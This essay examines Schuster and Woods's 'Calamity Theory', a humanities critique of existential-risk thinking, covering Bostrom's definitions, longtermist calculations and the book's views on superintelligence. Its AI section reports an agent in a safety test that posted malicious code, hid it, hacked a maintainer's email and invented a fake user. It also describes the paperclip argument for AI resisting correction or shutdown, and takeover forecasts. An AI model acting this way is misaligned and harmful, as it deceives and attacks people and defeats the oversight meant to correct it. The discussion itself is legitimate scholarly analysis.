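# Derek Woods and "Calamity Theory": A Humanities Critique of Existential Risk

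## Who is Derek Woods, and what is "Calamity Theory" arguing against?

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and runaway artificial intelligence (AI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and over the next two decades a small academic field formed around it, with institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and substantial funding from technology entrepreneurs. *Calamity Theory: Three Critiques of Existential Risk*, by Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods (2021), is a short book that criticizes the thinking behind that field.

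Both men are literary scholars who work on the environment. They accept that humans may go extinct, and they have no quarrel with preparing for disasters. Their target is a package of ideas that came along with the worry. The publisher's summary of *Calamity Theory* calls it "a curious mix of utilitarian ethics, statistical risk analysis" and advocacy for a transhuman future, in which technology would lift people out of reach of almost every threat. (Utilitarian ethics judges actions by the total well-being they bring about.)

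### From forestry to extinction

Derek Woods grew up on Vancouver Island and started out working for logging companies in British Columbia, he said in *Ecosystems and the Cultural Imaginary*, a November 2020 episode of the podcast Below the Radar. He considered a career in the sciences but moved into English departments because he wanted to write more philosophically. According to his McMaster University staff profile, *Derek Woods*, he earned a first degree in English and forest science at the University of British Columbia (UBC) and a doctorate in English and critical theory at Rice University in Texas. He then held a fellowship at Dartmouth College from 2017 to 2020 and taught English at UBC for two years. He is now an assistant professor of communication studies and media arts at McMaster, in Ontario, and still contributes to botanical research.

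Two of his interests matter for the book. One is what he calls ecotechnology. He uses the word for artificial ecosystems, from a sealed greenhouse to the Earth's climate now that people have altered it. He also uses it for the technical thinking behind ecological ideas, especially cybernetics (the twentieth-century study of feedback and control in machines and living things), and for the enclosed worlds of science fiction. He had therefore studied spaceships and terraformed planets as a critic before he wrote about people who hope to build them.

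Woods's other interest is scale. Speaking to Below the Radar, he discussed the Anthropocene, the proposed name for an age in which humans have become a geological force. He objected that the idea treats the whole species as one equally responsible actor, when colonial plantations and the factories they supplied did much of the damage. He added that the climate is being changed by a combination of people, cattle, maize and industry that nobody controls very well and that does not resemble an enlarged human being. He also said he opposed accelerationism, the view that the way out of capitalism is to speed it up, because it assumes that history has a direction.

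Some of this reappears in *Calamity Theory*, which warns in its third chapter that the choice of a timescale, or of a final stage of history, has an outsized effect on a theory's claims about the world. Woods may have written that passage, since he has a book in progress called "Scale Critique", but nothing in the chapter confirms it.

### Whose book is it?

Schuster, who teaches English at Western University in Ontario, is listed first on the title page of *Calamity Theory*, though some library records reverse the order. No chapter is credited to just one of them, so the book's arguments must be attributed to both Schuster and Woods, and only what Woods has said or written on his own can be attributed to him alone.

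The best record of that on this subject is *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*, an episode of The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology hosted by Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth. The web page gives an "updated" date of February 2025, but according to the podcast's episode list, the episode came out on 13 December 2022, fourteen months after the book. In it, Woods said that Schuster "really is the first author on this project" and took the lead because of his earlier work on extinction.

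The transcript attributes that remark to Schuster because it swaps the two men's labels in their opening introductions, so that "Woods" teaches at Western and "Schuster" says he is Derek Woods. The labels fit the content after that. Drage addresses each man by name before several answers, and the speaker labelled Woods describes a doctoral supervisor (Cary Wolfe, whom the transcript calls "Gary") who taught at Rice. When Drage asked about the book's treatment of Bostrom's vocabulary and wondered which of the two had written it, neither man claimed it.

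### Bostrom's definition, clause by clause

Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in March 2002, in the journal article *Existential risks*, while he was at Yale. (Woods, speaking from memory, put it in 2003.) Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

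The only test is how bad the outcome would be, so even a one-in-a-billion event qualifies if its outcome is bad enough.

"Annihilate" here means killing everyone. A plague that killed nine in ten people would be the worst event in history, but it would not meet this clause if the survivors could rebuild.

Schuster told The Good Robot that he and Woods spent a lot of time on Bostrom's odd phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life", which is broader than "humanity". It would include our remote descendants, whatever they had turned into, and on a plain reading it might include intelligent machines that people had built. Forests and coral reefs count only insofar as intelligent life needs them.

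An event has to meet both conditions in "permanently and drastically." A thousand-year dark age followed by recovery would be drastic but not permanent.

The phrase "curtail its potential" extends the definition to catastrophes that leave people alive. *Existential risk*, a reference article for AI safety researchers by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of the research, also includes an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

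Saying that potential has been lost requires some idea of what intelligent life could have become. Bostrom took his from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and bounded intelligence. His list of catastrophes includes the "bang", a sudden extinction, but also the "crunch", in which humans survive but never become posthuman. Schuster told the podcast that he found this definition astonishing because it makes anything short of one particular utopia a disaster.

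Woods himself distinguished transhumanism from the similar-sounding critical posthumanism. He described transhumanism as an extreme humanism that takes one human trait, generally rationality, and tries to multiply it free of the body. Critical posthumanism, the humanities tradition in which he trained, starts from the idea that "the concept of the human is the problem". On that view, a person is a body among other species and tools, and a mind separated from all of these would have lost what made it. The contrast is useful, but it relies on a particular kind of transhumanism, for which Woods's example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The statement by Bostrom that Woods and Schuster quote in the book is more moderate. It says that enhancement technologies should be widely available and that individuals should have broad discretion over which they use, which someone could accept without wanting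 to leave the body behind.

The other idea is longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. It gives existential risk its urgency. As Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the argument is that if the future could hold an enormous number of lives, even slightly reducing the chance of losing it may matter more than almost anything else one could do.

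Cremer and Kemp (2024), who write as existential risk researchers themselves, identify the same bundle as Schuster and Woods. In *Democratising Risk*, they find that utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions dominate their field, and they call the result the "Techno-Utopian Approach".

### The institutions, then and now

When Woods described the field for The Good Robot, he named the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which Bostrom had founded in 2005, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, a group in Boston with ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and another at Stanford. He was as interested in the funding as in the philosophy. Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had given millions, and Woods thought one could learn something about the ideology of Silicon Valley by studying what they funded. Musk's gifts included £1 million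 to the Oxford institute in 2015, according to the student newspaper Cherwell.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute shut on 16 April 2024 after nineteen years. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Oxford called the decision difficult and praised the institute's contribution, in a statement quoted in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that critics of existential risk had persuaded the faculty. Bostrom spoke of a "pressure to conform", and his former colleague Anders Sandberg of slow suffocation by bureaucracy.

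The book lost its main institutional target two and a half years after it came out, but the ideas it criticized had already spread. Some of the institute's offshoots, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become independent, according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. The Cambridge centre also outlasted the institute, and the University of Cambridge credits the centre's researchers with prompting governments and AI companies to take such risks more seriously.

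Woods himself raised a bigger difficulty for the book. He told the podcast that the field was changing fast and that he and Schuster had concentrated on "the early model", meaning the philosophy of Bostrom and of Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher. He said that many people who now work under the same name do policy-relevant risk analysis and have little use for that model. He thought the criticism still applied to the popular version in magazine articles and much-watched lectures. This narrows the scope of the criticism, because an argument against Bostrom's definition does not automatically apply to someone who studies pandemics at Cambridge.

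### Two meanings of "existential"

In Bostrom's phrase "existential risk," "existential" simply means that everyone's existence is at stake at once, just as a country's existence is at stake when it faces an existential threat.

Philosophers had been using the word differently. The existentialists were a loose tradition running from Søren Kierkegaard in the 1840s through Martin Heidegger to Jean-Paul Sartre and Simone de Beauvoir. They used "existence" to mean what it is like to be someone in particular: to have a body, know that one will die, depend on other people, and have to make something of one's life without a plan from God or nature that settles how. Schuster and Woods call this the existential condition and analyze it at length in their third chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*.

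They begin with the first-person point of view. No outside description of a person, however complete, can replace being that person. But people are also objects in the world, with weights and blood pressures, and Beauvoir called being both at once "irreducible ambiguity". They take from Heidegger the idea that nobody starts as a detached mind and then becomes interested in the world. People find themselves already in the middle of things, with others, and already caring how it goes. In this tradition, birth and death are conditions that a person must interpret and live with, as well as biological facts.

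The condition is therefore risky from the start, and riskier for some than for others. Schuster and Woods add Beauvoir on gender and Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and anti-colonial writer, on race, to argue that Heidegger's account of existence left out sex, race, parents and the need to eat.

Schuster and Woods complain that existential risk researchers pass over all this. They find it strange that they had not seen a discussion of what the word means "in any interview or essay by anyone in the field". As a point about vocabulary, this is weak, because Bostrom said exactly what he meant by "existential risk", and a writer who defines a term doesn't also have to give the history of its adjective. The claim is also a little too broad given the chapter's own evidence. Schuster and Woods go on to quote Sandberg, for years a researcher at the Oxford institute, who polled transhumanists informally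 and found many of them "clearly existentialist in outlook". Sandberg was writing about transhumanism and the meaning of life, not about the term "existential risk", but he had evidently noticed the connection.

The better version of the complaint does not depend on the word "existential". Bostrom counts mortality among the problems to solve. If the existentialists are right that people care about things, and find meaning in them, because they are mortal and vulnerable, then a programme to end mortality and vulnerability would remove the source of the care and meaning it set out to protect. As Schuster and Woods put it, for Bostrom "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". This is a substantive disagreement about what makes a human life worth having, but a transhumanist can reject the existentialist premise, since many people seem to care about their friends for reasons that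 have nothing to do with dying.

### The shape of the book

*Calamity Theory* was published on 19 October 2021. It has about 136 small pages and is free to read on the publisher's website under a Creative Commons licence. The University of Minnesota Press published it in Forerunners, its series for short works of thought in progress. That partly explains why Schuster and Woods sketch ideas, provoke readers, and move from Kierkegaard to the heat death of the universe in a single chapter.

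After an introduction come three chapters, with roughly one critique to each.

- **"Endgame Philosophy"**: by making the survival and growth of intelligence the thing at stake, Bostrom demotes past genocides and the extinction of other species to minor events.
- **"Probability and Speculation"**: existential risk theorists equate being rational with calculating, and put numbers on imagined futures without a proper account of how the unlikely differs from the impossible.
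- **"The Existential Roots of Existential Risk"**: the transhumanist remedy would abolish the mortal, dependent condition that gives people reason to care about the future at all.

The conclusion is about Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", a 2008 piece of fiction in which a posthuman from the far future writes to the people of our time, describes how wonderful life has become, and urges them to do everything they can to bring that future about.

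## Why does the book reject the way existential risk is defined and calculated?

### What counts as intelligent life?

Schuster and Woods's first objection is to the focus on intelligent life in Bostrom's definition of existential risk. In *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they say that he "never really defines" intelligence and gives some credence to IQ tests. Schuster made much the same point to The Good Robot and asked why emotional, artistic and social intelligence should matter less. Woods added that writers in the field switch between intelligent life, humans and civilisation, which makes it hard to tell what they are trying to protect.

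In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), however, Bostrom defined "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life. He added in a note that "intelligent" could be taken to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Schuster and Woods quote this article elsewhere in the chapter, so they could have dealt with the note. Its definition of intelligence is easy to meet and has nothing to do with IQ. Bostrom did not simply say *Homo sapiens* because the biological species may not match what people have reason to value. He argued that it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants changed so much that they could no longer interbreed with us. He also did not think intelligence was enough. One of his examples of a ruined future is a rich civilisation of machines that lack the consciousness to enjoy its wealth.

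The philosopher Hilary Greaves tests a series of definitions of existential risk. She starts with the loss of the human species, then imagines another species taking over. That species might also have the properties she thinks made humans special, which are intelligence and sentience (the capacity to feel). This suggests protecting "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" instead. But that definition would count people as lost if they had moved to thriving settlements on other planets, so it can't include "on Earth" either. Her careful work shows that people in the field do question their own terms, but it still assumes that something makes humans more valuable than other species, which Schuster and Woods don't accept.

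Woods traces the problem to the idea that intelligence could leave the body. He told The Good Robot that this was "a deeply Christian dream", a new version of the immortal soul. That may be fair to some transhumanists, but it doesn't count against Bostrom's and Greaves's definitions, which both list capacities that an ordinary mortal animal can have.

### Ranking lives by ability

Schuster and Woods take a more serious charge from the literary theorist Claire Colebrook. In *Lives worth living*, an essay on extinction and disability, Colebrook (2018) argues that scenarios like Bostrom's assume what kind of person humanity consists of. On her account, they treat the loss of everyone who has the ability that must survive as extinction, and the loss of other people as "merely" genocide. Schuster and Woods agree that measuring people by intelligence ranks some lives as worth more than others.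 They point to the long history of violence by people who thought themselves more intelligent.

Bostrom's definition alone doesn't support this, because it concerns whether anyone capable of science is left and doesn't rank the people who are. His 2002 list of dangers is better evidence, since it includes "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might fall short of its potential. If intellectually talented people had fewer children over a long period, he wrote, we might evolve into a less brainy but more fertile species. He didn't expect this to happen, because IQ scores had been rising and evolution works too slowly. But the entry still treats a fall in average ability as something that could ruin humanity's future, which is close to what Colebrook describes.

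Colebrook's conclusion is more drastic than theirs. In *A Conversation with Claire Colebrook*, Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues (2022) summarise it as the view that "the human and its world are not to be saved from extinction". Facing extinction might instead free us from the idea of the human and allow a new loyalty to planetary life. According to Schuster and Woods, she distrusts even the existentialists' talk of care, because Heidegger thought that only humans fully have a world to care about.

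*Calamity Theory* doesn't go as far as Colebrook. It argues that all reasoning, including hers, involves some calculation, and that institutions that aim at justice have to calculate rights and obligations. It would keep calculation as a tool and widen "intelligence" to include ecological, emotional and ethical kinds. This doesn't really answer Colebrook, because these are still scales of ability, and a person with a severe cognitive disability might do badly on them too.

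### Is it a catastrophe to stay human?

The 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (survival without becoming posthuman), shrieks and whimpers. On the podcast, Drage traced these names to T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". In a shriek, Bostrom wrote, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For instance, a human mind copied into a computer might enhance itself, take power and shut everyone else out. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things we value.

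The oddest entry is a crunch called "technological arrest", in which the step to a posthuman world proves too difficult. Even if nobody were harmed and people lived contentedly for a million years, Bostrom would still classify the outcome as an existential disaster. He did say that crunches were much less probable than bangs and should not dominate anyone's thinking.

In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom (2008) has a posthuman letter-writer present this future to readers so "that you may choose it for yourself". The letter-writer describes ageing as a cage and considers any death before the end of the universe too early for someone whose life is good. The invitation to choose is hard to reconcile with the list of disasters, because one person may decline it, but if all of humanity declined for good, that would count as a crunch.

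By 2013, Bostrom had relaxed his position. He dropped Eliot's words and now said humanity must reach "technological maturity", meaning economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum feasible. A mature civilisation would need to have every technology available, but would not have to use them all. He also admitted that we may not yet know what a good outcome looks like. If a reliable genie offered humanity one wish for its future, he wrote, we might pick the future that looked best and find it dismally flawed. He therefore thought it better to keep our options open and become wiser first.

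This largely answers Schuster's charge that Bostrom allows only one utopia, but a narrower objection remains. A society that decided, after careful thought, to stop well short of maximum control over nature, and kept to that decision forever, would count as "permanent stagnation", one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. Readers who find that absurd can still worry about human extinction. *Extinction of the human species* treats extinction risk as a subject in its own right, with existential risk as a related term, and people can study threats such as asteroids without holding a view about posthumans.

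### Genocide and the word "endurable"

Bostrom introduced his 2002 definition with a grid. One axis is the size of the group in danger, from a single person to the whole world. The other is the intensity of the harm, either "endurable" or "terminal". A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Only a danger that is both global and terminal is an existential risk.

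When Mackereth asked about the famines of the British Empire on The Good Robot, Woods said that such famines, like past genocides, fall outside the definition of existential risk and can only take "a backseat role". He found it "strangely ahistorical" to imagine an extinction in the far future and then use it to rewrite the significance of colonial genocide and twentieth-century wars. He cited Kyle Powys Whyte, an Indigenous environmental scholar who argues, in Woods's summary, that it is strange for settlers to start worrying about apocalypse now, because Indigenous peoples have been living through the end of their world for centuries.

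Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes some disasters without belittling them. He wrote that calling a risk endurable is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable", and his examples of endurable global disasters include a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, which he called extremely horrible. His grid treats genocide as equal in intensity to extinction, and he noted that several Indian nations had suffered genocide. He and Whyte are closer here than Woods suggests, since both recognise that a people's world can end while the species survives.

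Bostrom's tone is harder to defend. After listing the world wars, plagues and AIDS, he called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", because they had not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness. In a 2013 article, he printed a graph of world population and pointed out that the Holocaust scarcely registers on it. In a note to the same article, he observed that killing everyone "would at least be impartial", whereas genocide is often racist. The graph supports his argument that extinction would be on a different scale, but it can't measure how much a crime mattered, because hardly any crime in history would show up on it.

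The definition also underlies a practical rule that Bostrom calls "maxipok", and Woods's objection is strongest against this rule. Under it, anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. A future that included several genocides could be OK in this sense. Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb and said there are clearly other moral ends. Still, a donor who followed it strictly would pay to prevent a genocide only if that also made humanity's long-term future safer.

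### A hundred million lives

The argument for giving existential risk such priority is partly arithmetical. Bostrom starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys all future generations.

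Bostrom then estimates how many people that could be. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, it could hold 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Now suppose that someone lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, is

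10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

On this reckoning, a reduction in risk too small for anyone to notice is worth a hundred million lives.

He also gives a larger estimate of 10⁵² lives, in which future minds run on computers. He allows only a 1 per cent chance that this figure is right, and concludes that lowering the risk by just 10⁻²⁰ would be worth 10²⁰ lives. His figures actually multiply to 10³⁰, so he understated the result by a factor of ten billion. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because the argument depends on the future being enormous and hardly at all on the particular numbers.

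To multiply in this way, Bostrom has to assume that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that it doesn't matter when a life takes place or whether the person exists yet. He acknowledges that these are simplifications and that moral philosophers disagree about them.

Schuster and Woods object to the whole approach, in which "rational means quantification and mathematical calculation". They say that utilitarianism bases value on autonomous, self-interested subjects and that it becomes absurd at cosmic scales. The first claim is an odd description of utilitarianism, because utilitarians count everyone's well-being equally, and their critics more often complain that adding up well-being ignores the boundaries between people.

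One can also accept the method and question its inputs, which is a more damaging objection. Thorstad's blog series *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* sets out to show how such estimates have inflated the value of reducing the risk. One problem is that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives this century and then about ten million more. Bostrom reports that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century's risk are fairly typical. If every later century also carried a 10 per cent risk, humanity could expect to last roughly ten centuries, or ten billion lives at a billion per century. The same tiny reduction in risk would then be worth about a hundred lives instead of a hundred million.

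Bostrom gives reasons to expect the danger to fall. Once space has self-sustaining colonies, no disaster on one planet could kill everyone, and a technologically mature civilisation would be better at foreseeing threats. But he describes 10¹⁶ as the conservative estimate because it leaves out space colonies, so he can't use the colonies to support that figure. The figure of a hundred million lives depends on a forecast that the future will become very safe, which comes from the transhumanist side of his thinking.

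### Reasons other than totals

Bostrom and Ord both rely on more than totals. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thought we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project that includes justice, science and the arts. Bostrom also suggests that we may have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord appeals to obligations to past generations and to the possibility that we are the only intelligent life in the universe. Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* gives similar reasons and quotes Edmund Burke, who described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born.

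Someone can reject utilitarianism entirely and still want to prevent extinction, which weakens the book's attempt to treat the two as a package. But the other reasons for preventing extinction don't support the same ranking of priorities. A duty to pass on an inheritance does not imply that a one-in-a-hundred-million reduction in risk outweighs saving a city. Bostrom concedes that the priority of existential risk may vary substantially between moral theories. Ord keeps the large numbers alongside the other reasons. Los Angeles Review of Books' *In Optimism Lies Urgency* finds a different approach and attitude in *The Precipice* but says that Ord still affirms the overwhelming moral significance of securing humanity's future.

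### Looking back from the end of the world

Schuster and Woods also accuse Ord of thinking in the future anterior, the tense of "will have been". They make this argument in their second chapter and return to it in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, which compares two philosophers who look back at the present from the end of everything. In a dialogue by Jean-François Lyotard, one speaker says that because the sun will die, our wars, debates and passions are "dead already". Ray Brassier argues that the eventual extinction of the universe has already cancelled the meaning we find in things. Schuster and Woods call this "retroactive negation".

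They admit that Ord wants to prevent extinction, whereas Brassier thinks it is inevitable, but the difference is bigger than they allow. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* describes Ord's book as being about how our recklessness endangers a future that could be better than almost anyone believes. On that view, the present matters more because of what might follow, so "negation" is the wrong word. One could still worry that people alive today end up mattering mainly as guardians of the future.

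Schuster and Woods then say that existential risk theorists "seem to ignore the inevitable", since even posthumans could not survive the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains. This is mistaken about Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that running out of resources on an astronomical timescale might be "the best we can hope for". In 2013, he added that extinction by heat death would be an existential success if humanity had realised much of its potential by then.

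### Unlikely or impossible?

The book also accuses the field of never properly explaining how the unlikely differs from the impossible. But Bostrom had discussed a case that illustrates the difference. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know that this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because nobody could yet rule it out and people have to act on what they know. He later compared it to a cave that may contain a hungry lion. If you can't tell whether it does, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty.

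Bostrom draws on a 2010 paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, who pointed out that the calculation behind a tiny probability may be mistaken. Suppose physicists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious flaw, and the true chance in those cases is one in a thousand. The flawed cases alone add a risk of about one in a million, a thousand times the physicists' estimate.

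This answers the charge as Schuster and Woods put it, but it leaves unclear which disasters to exclude. If a disaster counts whenever someone assigns it some subjective probability, almost anything that someone can describe will qualify. Bostrom's 2002 list includes the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody will switch off. Even a minute probability, multiplied by 10⁵² lives, can outweigh every ordinary good. Bostrom acknowledges in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value in this way.

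### A related complaint from inside the field

Cremer and Kemp share the worry about hidden assumptions, but they are more concerned with the advice based on them. They warn of "response risk", the danger that the field will recommend measures that do more harm than good, and they say that history offers many precedents. They use history more specifically than Woods did on the podcast, treating past overreactions as evidence about future ones. Bostrom himself warned in 2013 that talk of speculative risks could be used to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties.

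Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral and empirical assumptions, learn from newer methods of risk assessment, and bring a wider range of people and approaches into the field's judgements. Unlike Schuster and Woods, they keep the concept of existential risk and apply it to the field's own mistakes. The wider public they want to include might side with Bostrom, who thought it plausible that most people in the world would come to favour reducing existential risk if they could deliberate about it.

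## What does the book say about AI and superintelligence?

Schuster and Woods are less hostile to Bostrom on AI than on most other subjects. They discuss it in a few pages of the chapter *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, mainly in response to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in almost every field, and Bostrom asked how people might build one and then fail to control it. Schuster and Woods call his analyses of machine ethics "lengthy and astute". They accept that a machine able to reprogram itself might escape its makers' control, and that good people could cause immense harm with it. Near the end of the chapter, they say that we might welcome "some kinds of superintelligence", which could give people more room to care for one another.

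They don't deny the danger, then. They object to what Bostrom and others assume about it.

### Whose values?

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the values that people intend. Schuster and Woods reply that people don't agree on values, so even if engineers could write ethics into a machine, they would still have to choose whose ethics to use. Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher who cites *Calamity Theory*, likewise complains in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that the technology industry tacitly assumes divergent human interests will fit neatly into simple ethical rules.

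This is a good objection to any plan to load one complete moral code into a machine, but alignment researchers often aim lower. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, and once led alignment research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises the goal as a superintelligence that "actually does what we ask the way we mean it". Two people who disagree about abortion can both want that, and neither wants a machine that lies to them. Their disagreement comes back later, though, because somebody has to be the "we" who asks.

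The technical problem has also changed since 2021. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord pointed out that language models have been trained on around a trillion words, including a great deal of moral argument. He thought the difficulty with AI systems was now "making them care" rather than giving them enough information about ethics.

Schuster and Woods add that humans are not aligned with other species either, and that Bostrom and others never reflect on this. Schuster told The Good Robot that our conflicts with animals should be a key place to study the conflicts we expect with machines. He is right, but the comparison makes the fear of AI more reasonable. Farmers and loggers displace animals because they want the land for something else and the animals can't stop them, rarely out of hatred. Schuster and Woods themselves report that many people in the field worry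 more about an indifferent superintelligence than a malevolent one.

The point about animals does count against the usual goal of alignment. A machine that did what most people now ask would continue factory farming and clearing forests, so alignment could succeed by the field's own standard and still be disastrous for other species.

### Who would want endless paperclips?

In Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a very capable machine to make as many paperclips as possible, and the machine turns everything on Earth, including people, into raw material. Schuster and Woods call this "a capitalist fever dream" and ask who would program such a machine.

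The paperclip story doesn't require anyone to intend the disaster. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the reasoning behind it. It is hard to say exactly what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and forgot about his food, and the factory owner need only forget to say when to stop. Very different final goals also call for the same intermediate ones, which is known as instrumental convergence. A system can't finish its task if someone switches it off or gives it a different task, and more resources nearly always help. If the owner notices the mistake and tries to correct it, the system therefore has a reason to resist, and a superintelligent one would probably succeed. The same reasoning applies to a system told to produce cancer cures instead of paperclips.

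Asking who would want paperclips blames the person who set the goal. Swoboda and colleagues examine a general version of this reasoning, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that if human failings cause the danger, we can work on those failings and needn't study AI takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues answer that if every oversight counts as a failing, the claim is true of all technology and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

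Grba has a better objection. He sees no reason why software with a preset goal would think of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, since domination would only be a means to making paperclips. But it was an open question in 2014 whether real software would ever use such means, and there is now some evidence on this.

Earlier in 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested an agent running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports Christiano's account of what happened. The agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and invented a user to argue that the code was reasonable, though nobody had given it the goal of deceiving anyone.

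The case shows an ordinary task leading to harmful means, but it is a single test, described by someone who was arguing that AI is dangerous. Taking over the world is a much bigger step, and that part of the story is supported only by argument.

Schuster and Woods say that the fantasy of an endlessly expanding superintelligence is modelled on the endless expansion of capital. If so, the word "capitalist" in their joke already answers the question they ask after it, because a company is just the sort of body that might tell a machine to get as much of something as it can without saying when to stop.

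### Does intelligence need a world?

Schuster and Woods also cite Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who used Heidegger's work to criticise AI research. In their summary, he argued that computers would never achieve general intelligence without a sense of being in the world. Dreyfus was writing mainly about programs that followed explicit rules. Someone who walks into a kitchen where a pan is on fire sees at once what matters, but a program with a list of facts about kitchens needs a rule for picking out the relevant ones, then another rule for when to apply the first, and so on.

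Dreyfus was largely right about those programs. Today's models learn from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. The agent in the British test had no body and did not face death, but it treated a software maintainer as an obstacle and tried to get round him with what looked like demand from users. That takes some grasp of a social situation, which Dreyfus thought a machine would lack. Christiano told Patel in November 2026 that there was a reasonable chance of AI systems "much better than humans at almost everything" within a year.

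As a prediction about what machines would be able to do, Dreyfus's "never" now looks wrong. A defender could say that the models got their sense of the world from the writing of millions of people who had bodies, or that skilful behaviour isn't the same as understanding. Either may be true, but a system that can manipulate people is no safer because it doesn't understand them.

Dreyfus's argument also fits poorly with the rest of the chapter. If he was right, superintelligence will never arrive, and Schuster and Woods needn't worry that its owners will dominate everyone else.

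Schuster and Woods use chess, where programs now beat every human player, to ask whether a game that the machine always wins is still a game. Chess still seems to be one, since people still enjoy playing one another. The worry makes more sense where people can't choose a different opponent, such as in politics or war.

### Both the goal and the problem

Woods told The Good Robot that for people like Bostrom, superintelligence is "both the goal and the problem", the thing most likely to destroy us and also what we are supposed to become. In the chapter, he and Schuster quote the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. They say Bostrom finds the prospect too promising to give up, because such a machine might manage the climate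 and cure our diseases.

Schuster and Woods fear the success of superintelligence almost as much as its failure. If a superintelligence could make or unmake species as needed, they write, "problems of existence and ecology would be replaced by programming problems". In their view, nothing would then be precarious and the existential condition would end.

Fearing a bad version of something while hoping for a good one isn't contradictory, and Woods himself described the field's position in roughly those terms. The chapter also welcomes some kinds of superintelligence, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that success would end the existential condition. A machine that did what people asked would leave them mortal unless they asked it not to, and they might remain mortal even if they did.

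The double attitude does cause trouble in practice, since the hope is a reason to keep building and the fear is a reason to stop. In September 2026, Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation while warning that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, asks why someone who believes this isn't ripping the wires out of the walls. This is fair to ask about Christiano's conduct, but he could be right about the danger even if he is wrong to sit on the board. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), he said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

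### Fear of AI without the posthumans

Schuster and Woods group the fear of AI with transhumanism and calculations involving astronomical numbers of future lives, and they reject all three. Christiano's recent warning is a good test of whether the fear of AI belongs in that group.

Christiano gave the lecture in Toronto in November 2026, in a public series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks. He began by saying that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, as humans are today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be like a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the odds at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast as they could.

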